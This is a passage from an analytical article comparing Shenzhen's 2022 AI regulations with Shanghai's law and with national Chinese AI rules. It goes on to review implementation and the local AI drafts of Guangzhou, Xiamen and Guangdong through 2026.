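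Neither law has rules on the ethics body's independence. Shanghai's at least calls the members experts, and it doesn't assign the committee's daily work to the department that promotes the industry. Shanghai also has a separate advisory committee on AI strategy, which Zhong (2022) covered in *Shanghai Rolls out Regulations to Boost AI Development* in Science and Technology Daily. Under Article 7, its members come from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations. The Shanghai law is more precise about who advises on growing the industry than about who advises on its ethics.

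### High-risk products

Shanghai's Article 65 puts high-risk products and services under "list management". Once the city publishes a list, a company can check whether its product is on it. Under Shenzhen's Article 66, officials instead weigh an application's risk level, setting and reach. This approach is more flexible but harder for a company to predict.

Products on Shanghai's list must go through a compliance review based on whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. This is stronger language than Shenzhen's "assessment", since a product can fail a compliance review. Shanghai's wording is probably also why Schildkraut and Zhang expected high-risk products in both cities to need a review before going on sale, although the phrase "compliance review" does not appear in Shenzhen's law. Shanghai's law does not specify who carries out the review, whether it must come before the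 sale or what happens to a product that fails. Like Shenzhen, Shanghai left the details to its city government.

Shanghai's Article 9 asks the city's industry department to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications, which Schildkraut and Zhang understood as a list of prohibited or restricted activities. Shenzhen's law has no equivalent. Such a list could stop some research before it produced anything to sell, but Article 9 does not require the city to adopt one.

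### Trials and minor violations

For medium- and low-risk products after release, Shanghai's law uses the word "control", which sounds stricter than Shenzhen's "tracking". "Control" could support a power to intervene, but neither law describes such a power, and the difference in wording means little without detailed rules.

The difference in trials is more important. Shanghai wants to promote trials of both medium- and low-risk products and does not require them to meet an advanced international standard. Shenzhen allows trials only of low-risk products that also meet the other conditions in Article 44. Shanghai also plans to explore a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under official supervision, often with some rules relaxed. But Shenzhen's article directly permits trials that meet its conditions, while much of Shanghai's depends on further action by the city government.

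Shanghai's best-known provision lets city departments list minor violations that they will not punish, though officials can respond with criticism, guidance or a meeting. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) remarks that Shanghai "even goes so far as to tolerate minor rule violations". That slightly overstates the provision, which authorises a list but does not itself excuse any violation. The list must follow national law, and China's Administrative Penalty Law already rules out punishment for minor violations that cause no harm and are promptly corrected. Companies would benefit mainly from knowing in advance which violations officials consider minor.

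China Daily quoted Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, who defended the provision by arguing that research is a process of "constantly making mistakes". This confuses failed experiments with breaches of the law. Failed experiments are not normally illegal, so they need no exemption, and a company that breaks the law may harm people even if it is doing research. The better argument is that a small company may break an unfamiliar rule by accident, and that a warning can fix the problem more cheaply than a fine.

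### Duties, protections and penalties

Shenzhen places more general duties on companies, which must assess the risks of their products and explain some of their algorithms. Shanghai's law has no general duty to assess risk, and its Article 16 encourages companies to submit evaluation reports and explain algorithms that involve the public interest.

Shanghai's regulations are more specific about some of the people AI affects. Under Article 69, employers that use AI to help with hiring, promotion, scheduling or discipline must not set discriminatory conditions. This would help the job applicants in the hiring example above whether or not they count as "users", because it applies directly to the employer. It is less clear whether an employer "sets" a condition when the software has learned a bias nobody intended. Article 70 also requires intelligent public services to provide alternatives where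 necessary for groups such as older and disabled people. Shenzhen's Article 42 supports products that protect such groups but does not require alternatives.

Shanghai's law also gives AI companies a commercial advantage that Shenzhen's lacks. Article 47 lets public bodies, with approval, buy innovative products without an open tender even when the price would normally require one. A start-up seeking its first government contract would probably care more about this than about either city's definition of AI.

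The two laws differ little on penalties. Shanghai's law has no clause corresponding to the last paragraph of Shenzhen's Article 72, but national laws on privacy, consumer rights and competition apply in Shanghai anyway. An employer that ignored Article 69 would face a penalty only if it had also broken one of those other laws.

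## National rules, implementation and other local AI laws, November 2022 to December 2026

National AI rules bind companies in Shenzhen directly, whether or not the city's own law mentions them. Chinese ministries and regulators issue most of them as departmental rules, which rank below national laws but apply across the country. Shenzhen's power to vary national law does not extend to departmental rules. If a local regulation conflicts with a departmental rule and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council under Article 106 of the 2023 Legislation Law. The State Council can decide on its own that the local regulation applies, but if it thinks the departmental rule should apply, it must ask the standing committee of the National People's Congress to decide.

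The AI law gives little cause for such a dispute because it adds duties without waiving any national ones, so companies have to follow both city and national rules. Article 65 also requires the ethics committee to work within national rules.

| National instrument | Date | Closest part of Shenzhen's law |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms for new-generation AI | Published September 2021, not binding | Articles 65 and 72, on ethical norms |
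| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Article 71, on explaining algorithms, and the ban on exploitative pricing |
| Rules on deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | The deep synthesis ban in Article 72 |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Articles 10 and 66, on supervision by risk |
| Science and technology ethics review measures | In force December 2023 | The ethics review in Article 72 |
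| Labelling measures for AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | The deep synthesis ban in Article 72 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | The general principles and the promotional chapters |

### Where national rules overtook the city's

The Regulations took effect on 1 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. National regulators had rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, and these now matter far more than Shenzhen's law for chatbots and image generators.

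Much of the difference between the national rules and Shenzhen's law comes from registration. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which are older than the Shenzhen law, require registration for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. The deep synthesis rules extended this duty to tools that generate or alter media. The generative AI measures added a security assessment, which in practice a public chatbot has to pass before release. The advance assessment in Shenzhen's law involves no official approval.

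On deepfakes, Shenzhen's law only bans using deep synthesis for prohibited purposes. The national rules that followed ten weeks later require companies to check users' identities, label content that could mislead people, and remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice. Since September 2025, the labelling measures have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data.

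National rules also supply much of the detail missing from Shenzhen's ethics review. Under the 2023 measures, an organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including outsiders and experts in ethics and law. The committee reviews a project before it starts. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks, then need a second review by outside experts. Later trial measures deal specifically with AI ethics review.

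Under the national rules, a company that refuses to publish the basic workings of its recommendation algorithm can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, whereas Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms carries no fine. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

People harmed by AI can also rely on new guidelines from the Supreme People's Court, which Shen Weixing, head of an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, explained in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). The guidelines require consent before anyone turns a real person's face or voice into a digital avatar, and they make liability depend on fault. Courts can also order a company to stop the disputed conduct before a lawsuit ends. A Shenzhen resident whose face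 appeared in a deepfake would get more help from these guidelines than from Article 72, which refers such cases to the Civil Code.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms and monitoring risks more closely. The article gives AI companies no detailed duties. Shenzhen's law contains roughly the same mix of measures, but at greater length.

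### Where the city's law goes further

Shenzhen's law covers more products than the main national AI rules, which apply to particular technologies and require registration only for services with influence over the public. The shelf camera in the earlier example falls outside nearly all of these national rules, but on a literal reading of Shenzhen's law it needs a disclosure and a risk assessment.

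Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms is also wider than the national one. Article 71 is not limited to one type of algorithm, while the national rule covers recommendation algorithms, a category that includes ranking, filtering and automated dispatch.

Shenzhen's regulations may also make voluntary national ethical norms compulsory. A government-appointed committee of experts issued the norms in 2021, setting out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. One of the six is that AI must be controllable and trustworthy, which includes people's right to stop a system at any time. Article 72 tells companies to follow ethical norms, and if it covers the national ones, they are compulsory in Shenzhen. That would bring back some of the concern about control that dropped out of the 2021 draft, although a company could reply that Article 72 refers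 to norms the city's own committee has written.

### A general AI law and the question of influence

China had no general AI law as of mid-October 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news weekly 瞭望 (Outlook). The article reported that work on a national law was speeding up. Bills normally go through three readings, usually about two months apart, so a bill is very unlikely to have passed by December unless it was already well advanced.

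Meanwhile, the number of narrower rules has grown. In China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), Wang Changqing of the China Internet Network Information Center counted about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025.

The national generative AI measures of 2023 call for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that is graded and categorized, and both ideas are also in Shenzhen's law. The shared wording is no evidence that national regulators copied the city, because the national rules on recommendation algorithms had already called for graded and categorized management in December 2021, eight months before Shenzhen passed its law.

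In one case, national policy clearly influenced Shenzhen's regulations. A planning and budget official at the Shenzhen congress told Outlook that in 2022 six national departments had encouraged regularly publishing lists of AI uses, and that Shenzhen then made this a legal duty of its government.

The evidence that Shenzhen's regulations influenced other local laws is much better. *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026), in Jiangsu's Xinhua Daily, reported that the drafters of the province's AI law drew on the experience of Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places to define the AI industry, because no national law directly covered the draft's subject. They plan for the provincial congress to pass it in early 2027, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展* (2026).

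Outlook also found that the new local drafts keep the risk model of the two 2022 laws. It summarised the model as assessment and risk warnings for high-risk uses, which is Shenzhen's wording, and advance disclosure and later control for the rest, which is Shanghai's.

Two scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law told the magazine that local laws could help lawmakers draft a future national law. Zhang Linghan said the local laws were an exploratory step towards national legislation, and Wen Yuheng thought the provisions those laws share could serve as a reference for it.

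### The ethics committee, the detailed rules and an inspection

No public record of the ethics committee's members turned up. The city may still have set up the committee through an internal notice, but it is unknown whether the committee has written the norms that Article 65 requires.

The industry bureau, which is supposed to do the committee's daily work, did not mention the committee in the city's main AI plan for 2025 and 2026. The bureau released the plan on 3 March 2025, and the trade news site Laoyaoba reproduced the text. The plan has 18 sections but only one sentence on governance, near the end, about "AI for good". Under it, the bureau and the city's cyberspace office are to help companies file their large models and encourage awareness of compliance. Filing is a national requirement, so the city's stated role here is to help companies meet Beijing's rules rather than to apply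 its own.

The plan also leaves out the implementing measures for risk-based supervision, and they are not among the nine government rules due in 2026 that Fan (2026), in *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录*, listed from the city's legislative plan. The measures may still exist, because the government could have issued them earlier or as a lower-ranking document. One of the nine rules will carry out another part of the AI law's programme by governing how the city opens public data.

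Shenzhen's congress has inspected how the law is working. It found a tendency to publish lists of AI uses without doing enough to put the products to work, the congress official told Outlook. The city later took up the congress's recommendations in its policies for becoming an "AI pioneer city". The article doesn't date the inspection, but it probably took place by early 2025, because the March 2025 plan is one of those policies.

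The inspection led to real criticism and apparently to a change in policy. But the official's account covers only promotion. It does not mention the ethics committee, the risk levels or companies' risk assessments, the parts of the law where an inspection would have been most informative.

Guangdong's provincial congress has also studied the industry. People's Daily's *广东省人大常委会统筹发挥监督、立法、代表作用* (2026) described a study lasting more than three months, in which a team from the congress's Standing Committee visited over 30 businesses in several cities. Managers at the robot maker UBTech in Shenzhen complained that a shortage of local parts kept costs high. The newspaper reported that the team made recommendations on parts, computing power, uses for AI, talent and funding.

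### Money, computing power and government customers

The city's promotion of AI is much easier to document. In February 2025 it announced a 10 billion yuan (about US$1.4 billion) fund for AI and robotics, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). It planned to raise another 4.5 billion yuan that year. This money would fund vouchers and subsidies covering up to 60 percent of a company's computing costs, capped at 10 million yuan per company.

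The action plan published the following month set targets for the end of 2026:

- more than 3,000 AI companies, over ten of them unicorns (private companies worth at least US$1 billion)
- average industry growth above 20 percent a year
- more than 80 exaflops of available AI computing power, or 80 billion billion calculations a second
- at least 100 new uses of AI in public services opened to suppliers each year

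The last target continues the practice the congress had criticised. By February 2025 the city had published four lists covering nearly 200 uses, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025). In the fourth list, the city asks for an assistant that can answer questions about government services with more than 90 percent accuracy.

Other uses have more serious consequences for the people involved. Shenzhen Daily reported that an AI system supported judges in 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases in the city's courts. A later government list describes a tool for about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes and their representatives, which would give legal advice and draft suggestions for arbitration, and flag risky cases to officials. Article 71's duty to explain algorithms in public decision-making should apply to systems like these.

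Shenzhen had over 1,300 AI companies in September 2022, as Shenzhen Daily reported at the time, and over 2,200 in February 2025. That is an increase of about 70 percent if both figures cover the same kind of company, which is uncertain. The increase can't be credited to the Regulations, because it coincided with the release of ChatGPT, a worldwide investment boom and large subsidies that the city could have paid without an AI law.

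Figures for the AI industry's size still conflict, as they did in 2022. People's Daily put Guangdong's core AI industry at over 300 billion yuan in 2025, about a quarter of the national total. That implies a national total of roughly 1.2 trillion yuan, but iResearch, a consultancy whose forecast Xinhua cited the same year, expected the national industry to reach only 811 billion yuan by 2028.

### Shenzhen's lawmaking in 2026

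The city government planned to submit 13 draft laws to the Standing Committee in 2026, none of which would revise the AI law. Fan lists seven new laws, including one on brain-computer interfaces, and six revisions. The committee also revised two laws related to AI that year that are not on the list.

The Standing Committee amended the law on smart and connected vehicles on 25 May. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress published the new text in the city gazette, and it took effect on 1 July. Highly automated cars no longer need the on-board driver that the 2022 version required, although most must keep manual controls. Cars without a driver may use only the areas and roads that the traffic police have approved. The city may now also explore opening all its roads to tests and trying out commercial services.

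The amended law also sets out who pays when an automated car is responsible for a crash. If a person was driving, or was supervising a conditionally automated car, that person pays. For highly or fully automated cars, the owner or operator pays and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. Under the Supreme People's Court guidelines, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability when a car has driver-assistance features, but Shenzhen's law covers only cars with higher levels of automation.

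The car law is much more specific than the AI law. A carmaker that wants to sell a model missing from the national catalogue must apply to the industry bureau, pass an official review and send the product to an approved testing body. Selling an unlisted car can bring a fine of three to five times its value, and testing one on the road without permission can bring a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. Cars must also record at least 90 seconds of data before an accident or fault. The same legislature wrote both laws within ten weeks of each other in 2022, so inexperience with concrete safety rules does not explain why the AI law is vague. However, a car is much easier to define and test than "artificial intelligence".

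The other revised law supports small businesses and took effect on 1 November 2026. It provides for help with premises, computing power, data and finance for "one-person companies" built around AI, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展* (2026). It also directs the city to buy more from small businesses in general and gives them priority for AI trials when other conditions are equal. This restores a little of the procurement preference for AI that lawmakers dropped from the 2021 draft.

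### The Guangzhou, Xiamen and Guangdong drafts

Guangzhou, the provincial capital, was furthest along. Its congress published a revised draft on 17 August 2026 and planned a third reading and vote in October, according to Guangzhou Daily's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026). No report of the result was found.

The draft calls for inclusive, prudent and graded supervision, much as Shenzhen's law does, but some of its prohibitions are more concrete. Yangcheng Evening News' *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026) quoted a ban on causing AI to generate false information. Another ban would prohibit operating without an effective "safety intervention mechanism" in self-driving, medical assistance and other uses that affect people's safety or property. The mechanism is presumably a way for a person or a backup system to step in. This ban comes closer to addressing the loss-of-control risk in Shenzhen's 2021 draft than anything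 in the law Shenzhen adopted.

Guangzhou would also have an expert committee, with members from leading companies, that would meet once a year and advise on developing the industry. Shenzhen's ethics committee has a much stronger formal mandate.

Guangzhou is not a special economic zone, and neither are Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi, which were also drafting AI laws in 2026. Their drafts suggest that the limits on what ordinary cities can legislate on are looser in practice than on paper. Shenzhen might therefore have been able to pass an AI law without its zone power, though it would have needed the province's approval.

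Xiamen, in Fujian province, does have zone powers. Its Standing Committee gave a draft AI law a first reading on 26 August and a second on 21 October, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026) and Southeast Net's *厦门市人大常委会审议四部法规草案* (2026). No report of its passage turned up either. Xiamen Daily described graded and categorized supervision as a principle but gave no details of the risk levels. It gave more space to promotion, including "AI commissioners" whom the city would station in departments and industrial parks to find uses for the technology.

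Guangdong's draft was at an earlier stage. The province had asked for public comments by September, and Outlook expected the provincial Standing Committee to give the draft a first reading soon. The magazine reported that the new drafts generally base risk grades on how and where people use an application, and that they gather national duties such as security assessments, ethics reviews and labelling into one text. It gave no risk provisions specific to Guangdong. If the provincial law passes, it will also apply in Shenzhen, except where the city's own law validly departs from it.
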